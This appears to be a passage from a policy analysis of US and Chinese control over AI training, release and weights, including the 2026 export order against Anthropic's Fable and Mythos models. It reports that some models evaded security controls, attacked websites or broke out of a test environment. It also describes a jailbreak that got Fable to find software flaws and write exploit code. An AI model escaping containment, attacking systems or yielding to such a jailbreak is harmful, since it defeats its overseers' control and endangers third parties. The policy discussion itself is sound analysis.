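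The industry's objections probably made rejection easier for a government already inclined to reject the protocol, but it is hard to say how far they decided the outcome. The government also had its own laboratories to protect. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed secret American research that included building a model of a Soviet germ bomblet. Officials said the work was defensive, but an inspector might have disagreed. The Clinton administration had also had doubts about parts of the text, despite its public support.

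### Which conditions AI shares

The chemical companies gave up almost nothing they sold. AI companies would have much more to lose from a limit on training, since the next model is their main product. An agreement that stopped models from helping people build weapons would be closer to the chemical case, because hardly any company makes money from such help. Leaders might therefore find it easier to win companies' support for a ban on particular uses than for a pause in training.

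Chemical companies also accepted inspections because their foreign rivals had to accept them too. An AI treaty that bound both American and Chinese laboratories could offer the same reassurance, while a promise by one president could not. AI has no equivalent yet of the chemical treaty's restrictions on trade with countries that stay out, although governments that control the supply of advanced chips could create something similar.

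Inspectors can check tonnes of thiodiglycol against a company's accounts, and they could check computing power in roughly the same way. Keeping the thresholds up to date is the harder task. Members of the chemical treaty did not change its schedules until 2019, after Russian agents had used a Novichok nerve agent in England. An AI threshold might last a year or two before better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing power. Moreover, anyone who obtains a copy of a trained model can carry it away on a few disks.

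On trade secrets, AI looks more like the drug industry than the chemical industry, because an inspector who wants to know what a model can do may need access to the model itself. The failure of the biological weapons protocol in 2001 is therefore as relevant a precedent as the chemical treaty's entry into force in 1997. The larger problem is that the chemical treaty took years to put into effect, and leaders may want companies to stop within months. A president would then have to rely on statutes that Congress had already passed, such as those on exports, which might not reach far enough.

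## Who decides what AI models are trained and released, in the United States and China

An American company does not need the government's permission to train a frontier model. According to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), the United States has no comprehensive federal law on the development, deployment or use of AI. China has no single AI law either. Its regulators write narrow rules for one technology or risk at a time, which Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* (2026) calls a "small-incision" approach. Those rules let Chinese officials stop some, but not all, of what a developer might do with a model.

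The fourth premise of the argument about leaders and AI is that firms and agencies share decisions about which models are trained and released. The table lists who, in late 2026, could stop a model at each step from training to use.

| Step | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer; in practice also its chip and cloud suppliers | The developer; officials can restrict its supply of chips |
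| Use inside the company | The developer | The developer |
| Release to the public | The developer; states require disclosure | The internet regulator, which can withhold registration |
| Publication of weights | The developer | The developer; since October 2026 the Commerce Ministry requires some to register first |
| Use by government agencies | The agency and the developer, by contract | The agency, under central guidelines |
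| Use by other firms | The developer, by contract | The developer; local regulators register the applications |

### Training the model

In the United States, a developer's managers decide whether to train a model, though their board or investors may be able to overrule them. Suppliers also have some influence, because most developers rent computing power from a handful of cloud companies and nearly all depend on Nvidia's chips (Google, which designs its own, is the main exception). A supplier that refused to serve a developer could delay a training run by months, but it would lose a large customer and often hurt its own investment. Amazon, for example, has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and rents computing power to it. According to Slaughter and May, when Amazon became worried about Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026, it reportedly took its concerns to the treasury secretary, Scott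 Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing.

The US government has little formal role in this step. The Commerce Department controls exports of chips, and in June 2026 it used its export powers to order Anthropic to cut off foreign users from two finished models. But Congress did not write those powers to stop a company from training a model in the United States.

Chinese developers also decide for themselves whether to start a training run. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), its main rules on generative AI, exempt companies and institutes that develop a model without offering it to the mainland public. A shortage of chips limits developers more than rules do. American export controls keep the best chips out of China, and ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates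 that by October 2026 no released Chinese model had taken as many as 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and that the largest had taken about a fifth of that. Chinese laboratories have adapted to the shortage, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), though their engineers spend a lot of time making models run on Chinese chips.

Beijing has sometimes made the shortage worse on purpose. In September 2025, according to press reports, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Officials later told state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips. They seem to have wanted to help Chinese chipmakers rather than slow AI down. Still, Xi Jinping could use the same pressure to carry out a promise to slow AI development. It would work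 less well on companies that rent servers in South-East Asia.

### Using it inside the company

A developer often uses a new model internally for weeks or months before anyone outside the company can. Neither the United States nor China requires government approval for this internal use, although it may be the most dangerous stage. A company that built a system able to do most AI research would probably use it in-house first, and an agreement that covered only releases would not apply to that use.

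Models can also cause harm before a company sells them. According to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Anthropic and OpenAI reported in the summer of 2026 that their models had evaded security controls and attacked other organisations' websites. Ding and Anderson also report that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, broke out of a test environment at the British government's AI Security Institute but did not try to attack any websites.

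American officials see some models at this stage because the companies let them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) describes voluntary arrangements that allow the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American warheads, and the national laboratories have also tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting for whether they could help someone acquire a nuclear or radiological weapon. CAISI cannot forbid a release, and Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 leaves developers to decide whether to show officials a model early.

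An Asia Society briefing finds that the US officials who know how to test AI models mostly lack power over them, while the officials with that power can't test them. It calls this the "expertise-authority gap" and finds the same gap in China, where no body has a clear mandate to evaluate the risks of frontier models.

California law requires AI developers to disclose some information that they give the federal government only voluntarily. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to send its emergency services office summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. If an agreement with China ever depended on knowing what American developers do in-house, the president might have to ask California for that information.

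### Releasing it to the American public

In the United States, the developer also decides whether to release a model, and state laws mainly govern what it must disclose. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Those larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model they release, and must tell the state about serious incidents, normally within fifteen days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data.

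New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, follows California's approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois legislators have addressed the same subject in SB 315.

Legislators in California and New York had first passed stronger bills. California's SB 1047 of 2024 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have required them to be able to shut it down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature included a similar ban on dangerous releases in the RAISE Act of 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law close to the one California enacted. The states that came closest to controlling releases therefore ended up requiring documentation, which can help people check whether a company is keeping a promise but can't force the company to keep it.

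Slaughter and May report more than 1,800 AI bills in 46 state legislatures by July 2026, and say that President Trump has issued executive orders attempting to limit state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, though Congress could override one by statute. A president who promised Beijing that American companies would face more or fewer rules would therefore need help from Congress or the states.

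### Releasing it to the Chinese public

In China, the CAC's 2023 rules require companies to complete a security assessment and a filing for any generative AI service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In practice this covers almost any service the public can chat with. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe two separate filings, one with the central CAC for the algorithm and one with its provincial office for the generative service.

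Specialists have disagreed about whether this amounts to a licence. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who said that many companies merely registered their assessments with a local office. Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, wrote that officials withheld acceptance until the model satisfied them. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024 who had guided companies through the process, and found that the algorithm filing is the easy part. For the generative service, the company gives officials test accounts before launch. Officials, or perhaps contractors, question the model, and the company adjusts it until they are satisfied, sometimes over several rounds. No model can formally fail, but this process can go on for a long time.

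This supports Sheehan's reading, at least for services aimed at the public, over which the CAC regularly uses its veto. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 services completed the national filing from April 2024 to the end of 2025, 446 of them in 2025. The CAC does not publish a list of the services it held back. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) reports that the CAC approved seven AI services for smartphones in July 2026. Apple had launched its service in the United States in October 2024, though its delay in China may also have had commercial causes.

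The veto may be less useful for an agreement about dangerous AI, because the CAC built it to control political content. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected the tests to focus mainly on content. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, says the CAC and the bodies under it have begun to look at cyberattacks, psychological harm and AI agents in the past two years or so. A 2025 framework from two of these bodies covers loss of human control and now guides work on technical standards. The industry ministry is also involved. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported in July that Chinese authorities had started building a safety benchmark for AI models.

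Officials' choice of what to test matters a great deal if companies test little else. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and nine of those results were available by the launch date. The companies may have tested more in private, and the CAC requires internal test documents for registration. But Asia Society also found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with the rules. If so, the CAC could change what all nine companies test by changing its requirements.

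It can also write new rules quickly. On 27 December 2025 it published draft rules on services that imitate human personalities and emotions, such as AI companions. Among other things, the draft would bar providers from generating content that endangers national security (Rahmat Lim, *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*, 2026). The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026, 200 days after the draft, and ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to disable customised human-like agents ahead of that date. The United States, by contrast, took almost seven years after signing the Chemical Weapons Convention to issue the regulations that applied it to American chemical companies. But companion services are a side business for ByteDance and Alibaba, and a limit on their best models would cost them much more.

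The CAC also punishes companies after they release a product. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports sanctions against the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking the rules on labelling AI content. Under the 2023 measures, regulators can suspend a service if a violation is serious or the provider refuses to correct it.

### Publishing the weights

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its control over the model. Developers elsewhere can download the weights, run them on their own machines and adapt them (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). In the United States, the developer alone decides whether to publish. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025 would have required export licences for the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted published weights, and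 the Trump administration rescinded it that May.

China left the choice to developers as well until 16 October 2026, when the Commerce Ministry and the science ministry issued Announcement No. 48. It proposes to add 23 AI technologies to a list of exports that China bans or licenses. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a company would need a licence to export the core technology, including weights, of a model that meets any of these tests:

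- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model;
- it ranks in the world's top ten in certain capabilities.

China's planned export curbs would ban exports of some technologies, such as AI that generates malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure. The Chinese ministry's stated aims include preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The curbs also fit an older policy of guarding Chinese technology. China put algorithms on the same export control list in 2020, when the first Trump administration was trying to force a sale of TikTok.

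The licensing rules were still a draft in late November. But a duty to register took effect immediately, and it covers licensing model weights to users abroad, as the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) notes. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas by 22 October, according to a social media account with ties to state television cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

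It is unclear how much control this gives the government over open-weight releases. The ministry has promised "automatic" licences for open-source technology, but no procedure for them exists yet. In *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, Colville says he thinks the government mainly wants to monitor releases, because open-source AI is central to its strategy. He adds that the ministries could later use the same mechanism to delay or block releases. The draft also exempts anything already in the public domain, which ChinaTalk points out gives companies a reason to publish their largest models before the rules become final.

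Companies have started to adjust anyway. In November, Ding and Anderson reported that Tencent had removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before release, that Moonshot had done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that Alibaba had launched its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. If the draft caused this, Chinese officials changed several companies' releases within about a month without a binding rule. Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons to keep its best model closed, as American companies do. Removing dangerous functions or data may not reduce a model's cyber ability much. Colville notes in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that Moonshot removed dangerous cyber-related data, but its model still scored only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key measure of cyber ability.

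### Agencies and other firms

A government agency that wants to use a model is a customer, and it can bargain or walk away. In early 2026 the US Defense Department quarrelled with Anthropic over the limits the company placed on military uses of its models, and moved to cut it off as a supplier. A defence secretary can thus punish a company for refusing, which gives firms that want government contracts a reason to comply. But Anthropic could still refuse, and it went on training models and selling them to other customers. Hercules, the rocket company that had Soviet inspectors outside its Utah plant, had far less choice because the government was its main customer.

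China's central government gives agencies guidance on using AI models. The Cyberspace Administration of China and the national planning agency issued the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* in 2025, but these do not recommend particular models or tell agencies how to choose one.

Other firms usually use a model through the developer's servers, and in both countries the developer can cut off a customer who breaks its terms. Chinese regulators also keep a register of these users. By the end of 2025, local offices had recorded 435 applications that use an already approved model, according to MLex. The draft export controls do not cover this kind of access, even for foreigners. A government that may want to reverse its decision has good reason to prefer it, because a company can shut off access to its servers but cannot delete a copy of the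 model on someone else's computer.

### How much Xi could order

Beijing has more power over Chinese companies than the formal rules give it. The Communist Party has organisations inside most large ones. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got a seat on its board. In November 2020 regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from listing its shares two days before trading was due to begin, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. An American president could not block a share listing by OpenAI with a phone call.

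Chinese officials can also make it hard for people and companies to leave the country. Press reports in 2025 said that AI entrepreneurs and researchers had been warned against visiting the United States, and that some DeepSeek employees had had to give up their passports. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved from China to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to be bought by Meta, but a Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal. ChinaTalk argues that Announcement No. 48 in effect turns that decision into a general rule, because companies must now register a change to foreign ownership of any listed technology.

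Much of this pressure never becomes public. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry spent a month discussing limits on foreign access to top models with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others. That was three months before the announcement.

The Chinese state still has trouble acting as one body. The CAC, the Commerce Ministry, the industry ministry, the science ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans the economy, all have a share of AI policy. Sheehan says the leadership told the NDRC to coordinate the others after ChatGPT appeared but never announced this, and that nobody outside knows how well it works. The Soviet Big Five at least had a fixed membership and a joint note that everyone signed. In early November 2026, less than three weeks after the Commerce Ministry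 proposed to license exports of leading models, the CAC co-hosted a conference celebrating open-source AI. The two positions can be reconciled, since the ministry also promises that licences will be easy to get, but a company deciding whether to publish a model has to guess which agency will matter more.

Local governments in China have their own economic interests in AI companies, and officials may delay if they have to slow down a company their city part-owns. State funds from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in March 2025, and cities across China subsidise computing power for AI firms they hope to attract. Provincial CAC offices also handle part of the registration process, though Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether those offices test models themselves or only forward the paperwork.

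Premise 4 is broadly true of the United States and only half true of China. Xi could probably stop a public release within days. He could probably also stop a large training run at a known company, although no published rule provides for it. It would be harder for him to be sure that nobody was training a model in secret, and harder still to prove that to Washington. The Soviet state owned its biological weapons laboratories, and their work continued while Gorbachev's government denied it.

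### How long a company's promise lasts

Without a law, an American president could ask companies to promise restraint themselves. They have done so several times since 2023.

On 21 July 2023 President Biden announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised, among other things, to have new frontier models tested internally and externally before release, to protect unreleased weights from theft and to report publicly on what their models could do. The commitments were to last until regulations on substantially the same subjects came into force. The text contained no penalties and assigned nobody to check compliance.

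Sixteen companies went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, agreeing to set thresholds for severe risk and to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below the threshold. Zhipu, a Chinese company, made the same promise as its American rivals. The number of signatories later rose to twenty, but only about a dozen had published a framework by the end of 2025. Google, which had published a framework, released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 without the usual safety report and published the report some weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its word, but the company said it was honouring its commitments.

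Biden backed up the 2023 promises with an executive order that October. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to require companies to tell the Commerce Department when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share their safety test results. The order did not allow officials to stop the training. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Trump's successor could revoke Executive Order 14409 the same way.

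Anthropic's pledge is the most informative case because it was specific and the company seems to have meant it. In September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind what its models could do. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer commits Anthropic to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI had similarly said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

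These are commitment problems of the kind Fearon described. Each company might accept a pause that bound everyone but would lose by pausing alone, so its unilateral promise to pause is least reliable when competition is fiercest. This is partly good news for a president, because if Anthropic has described its reasons honestly, a rule that also covered its rivals, including Chinese ones, would remove its main objection to stopping. The chemical companies took the same view of inspections. But a company that simply wanted to keep going could give the same reason, and nobody would know whether it was sincere until a binding rule was on offer.

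SB 53 makes these promises slightly firmer. California can fine a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework. But the developer may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change within thirty days. Anthropic's revision would therefore have been legal under the law, which was already in force. A foreign government that relied on such a promise would learn that the promise had ended but would have no way to object.

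### Six firms or twenty

The more firms an agreement covers, the less likely it is that all of them will comply, even if each one is reliable. Suppose each firm complies with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that all comply is 0.95⁶, or 0.74, for six firms and 0.95²⁰, or 0.36, for twenty. For six American developers and the nine Chinese ones in the SemiAnalysis count, it is 0.46. The chance also falls over time. If 0.95 is the chance that a firm complies for one year, the chance that six firms all comply for three years is 0.40.

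For a 95% chance that all twenty comply, each would have to be 99.7% reliable. It is hard to imagine how anyone could establish that a company or a Soviet marshal was that reliable.

A shared supplier makes the agreement more likely to hold. Suppose a firm needs more chips to break the agreement, and the supplier notices and refuses to sell them four times out of five. The chance that any one firm gets away with a breach then falls from 0.05 to 0.01. If a single regulator can approve or block every firm, only one decision can go wrong, rather than one for each firm.

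| Who has to act | All of six firms comply | All of twenty firms comply |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm alone, 95% reliable | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Each firm, with a supplier that stops four breaches in five | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| One regulator that is 95% reliable and that every firm obeys | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If a single regulator fails, all six firms break the agreement at once, a drawback the table does not show. The chance of this is one in twenty, compared with about one in 64 million when firms act independently. The average number of violators is 0.3 out of six either way. Which arrangement is better depends on whether a single violator is enough to ruin the agreement, as it would be if one company could build the system that the other side fears.

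The assumption of independence also understates the risk in one respect. Anthropic's and OpenAI's revised policies both, in effect, allow them to loosen their restraint if others show none. One breach would then make the next more likely, and a 26% chance that at least one firm fails could become a substantial chance that most do.

China's registration system is closer to the bottom row of the table, but only for public services and the hazards the CAC tests for. American voluntary promises are closer to the top row. So are Chinese firms when it comes to training, unless officials use chips or private pressure to hold them back. American firms could move to the middle row if Nvidia and the cloud companies agreed or were required to refuse computing power to a violator, though that would do little about a company that already owns all the chips it needs.

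None of these arrangements helps once a company has published a model's weights, because everyone with a copy would then have to comply. If only 200 people had downloaded the model and each had a 95% chance of deleting it on request, the chance that all of them would delete it would be about 1 in 28,500, and anyone who kept a copy could make more.

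## How Washington stopped and cleared AI releases, June to September 2026

At the start of June 2026, the US government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Within four weeks, it had forced two of Anthropic's models offline, allowed them back online, and persuaded OpenAI to delay the public launch of one of its models.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models had strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". A participating developer could give officials access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it, and would choose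 those partners with the government.

The section on the framework ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer covers only that section of the order, so it did not prevent the Commerce Department from demanding a licence under an older law, which the department did ten days later.

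### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. A person close to Anthropic said the government had tested Fable beforehand and approved its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

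At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required the company to get a licence before exporting either model anywhere or giving any foreign national access to it, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everybody, as it explained that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

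On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he cited "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. Lutnick said publicly that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

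Anthropic published its own commitments in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) on the day Lutnick lifted the controls. The company promised to expand officials' early access to important new models and their safeguards, warn them promptly about serious ways around those safeguards, and provide computing power for government research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, so it is hard to tell how much the company conceded to get the controls lifted.

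### The disputed flaw

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors and suppliers, had found a jailbreak, or a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Gizmodo, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials about it. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was and how Anthropic responded.

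*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's version of events, as told by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks said a highly credible partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused because it put its consumer product ahead of safety. He described the export order as a reluctant last resort. In his letter, Lutnick gave the related reason that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models.

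Anthropic replied that the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it. The flaws it found were few, minor and already known. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. The company said testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable without finding a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of hacking abilities. It doubted any developer could prevent narrow jailbreaks. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled models over narrow jailbreaks like this one, developers would essentially have to stop releasing new models.

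Anthropic's account is easier to check, because it named models that outsiders can test, while the government published no evaluation. But Anthropic's tests concern what Amazon's researchers obtained from Fable, and the same method might have produced something worse on other software. An official who heard of the jailbreak three days after launch could reasonably have worried about this possibility. Sacks's claim that Anthropic refused to act is harder to assess. In its statement that Friday, the company did not mention any earlier request and said it had received only verbal evidence of the problem.

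Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests. This outcome fits either side's account, since the government could say it had obtained the fix it wanted and Anthropic could say it had closed a minor gap. When a congresswoman asked who had analysed the risk, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre (S&P Global, 2026). That is awkward for the government, because Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong".

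### An earlier quarrel

Some observers suspected that the government was retaliating against Anthropic, which had refused earlier in the year to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February and 3 March, Trump and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a "supply chain risk" to national security. They ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defense contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic sued, and dozens of scientists and researchers at its competitors OpenAI and Google supported it in a joint letter to the court, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*.

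Hegseth welcomed the June order as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), an early analysis of the order, found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic's models. Two weeks later, the government also asked OpenAI to restrict a release, although OpenAI had agreed to supply the Defense Department. The simplest reading is that officials genuinely feared the new models' hacking abilities and had less patience with Anthropic than with OpenAI.

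The supply-chain dispute also shows how long such cases take to resolve. A federal judge in California ruled against the government on 27 August, six months after the first action. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the judge called the government's record "slim". The whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation.

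The two courts applied different laws to the same facts. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system, while the law in the Washington case covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it.

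### How an export letter reached a chatbot

The Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence for certain exports by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect on receipt. The department does not have to publish the letter or invite comments first. It had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

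Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the June letter. The first was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation on exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. It is hard to see how the second justifies keeping a model from a Canadian programmer, and the law firm found no precedent for using it against all foreign persons worldwide.

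The letter applied to people inside the United States through the deemed-export rule, which treats an American company's release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there as an export to that person's home country. The rule is easy to apply when an engineer hands over a blueprint, but it is much less clear that Anthropic has released any technology when a foreign student gets an answer from Fable, because the student never receives the model's weights.

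Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the government might be trying to control, and its legal position gets weaker as the control gets broader.

| What the government controls | Who loses access | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who work with them | Strongest, since the weights are the technology itself |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who might obtain them | Arguable, if an answer counts as information needed to develop or use a controlled item |
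| Any use of the running model | All foreign users | Weakest, since the department has treated remote use of software as a service |

The main problem with the broadest control is that the Commerce Department has previously advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. According to Mayer Brown, the department said this in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. House members evidently thought the department did not yet have this power.

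The department could answer that access amounts to handing over the technology slowly, because a foreign laboratory can learn a great deal about a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would work. Skilled engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes that version. If the possibility of laborious copying does not make sharing a program a controlled release, it probably does not make sharing a chatbot's answers one either.

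On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, raised a different objection in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. Kessler told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that an "is informed" letter did not need one.

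Export law gave Lutnick no authority over American users, but they lost Fable because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. A company that checked its customers' passports could obey a similar letter and keep serving Americans, so the government may lose the power to switch a model off for the whole country as companies get better at verifying identity.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

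On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a small Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued to overturn the order. Its programmers in Canada had lost access to Fable at once, and the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. Legion argued that the department had exceeded its powers and also invoked a statutory protection for informational materials. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked in Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI.

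Legion dropped the case a few days after the government lifted the controls, Sawicki (2026) reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. The government therefore kept a power that had worked in practice but that no court had examined. Anthropic was not a party to the suit and emphasised throughout that it was working with the administration.

### Other powers a president might try

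The Defense Production Act comes closer than export law to giving a president power over AI training inside the United States. It allows a president to make companies put defence orders first, to allocate materials, services and facilities, and to demand information. President Biden relied on the power to demand information for his reporting rules. A president might go further and order cloud companies to reserve computing power for defence customers, which would leave less for a training run. But Congress wrote the act mainly to get things made, so a company could argue that it does not cover an order whose real purpose is to prevent something from being made. Congress also has to renew most of the act's powers periodically.

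A lesser-known part of the act, which may be more useful for a pause, gives competitors a defence against antitrust claims when they make a voluntary agreement under government supervision to meet a threat to national defence. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this provision in 2020 to coordinate suppliers of medical equipment during the pandemic. It could protect AI companies that agreed with each other to stop training from lawsuits for colluding to restrict supply, but it could not make an unwilling company join.

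The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president restrict many dealings in which foreigners have an interest, once he has declared an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The United States already uses it to restrict some cloud services under its sanctions on Russia. According to Harvard Law Review, the act is an even weaker legal basis than export law for an order like the one in June, because it exempts informational materials, and a model's answers may well qualify. It is still less suited to restricting training, because an American laboratory that trains a model for its own use in an American data centre may have no foreign customer.

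The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and its chairman opened an investigation of several AI companies in 2026, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The commission has long treated broken privacy promises as deceptive. It might treat a company that announced a pause and secretly kept training the same way, but it could act only after discovering the breach.

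A president who goes beyond these statutes risks losing in court, as Truman did over the steel industry. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Although he could order the use of an atomic bomb on his own authority, the Supreme Court ruled six to three within two months that he had no power to take the mills, and he had to give them back.

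### OpenAI waits for permission

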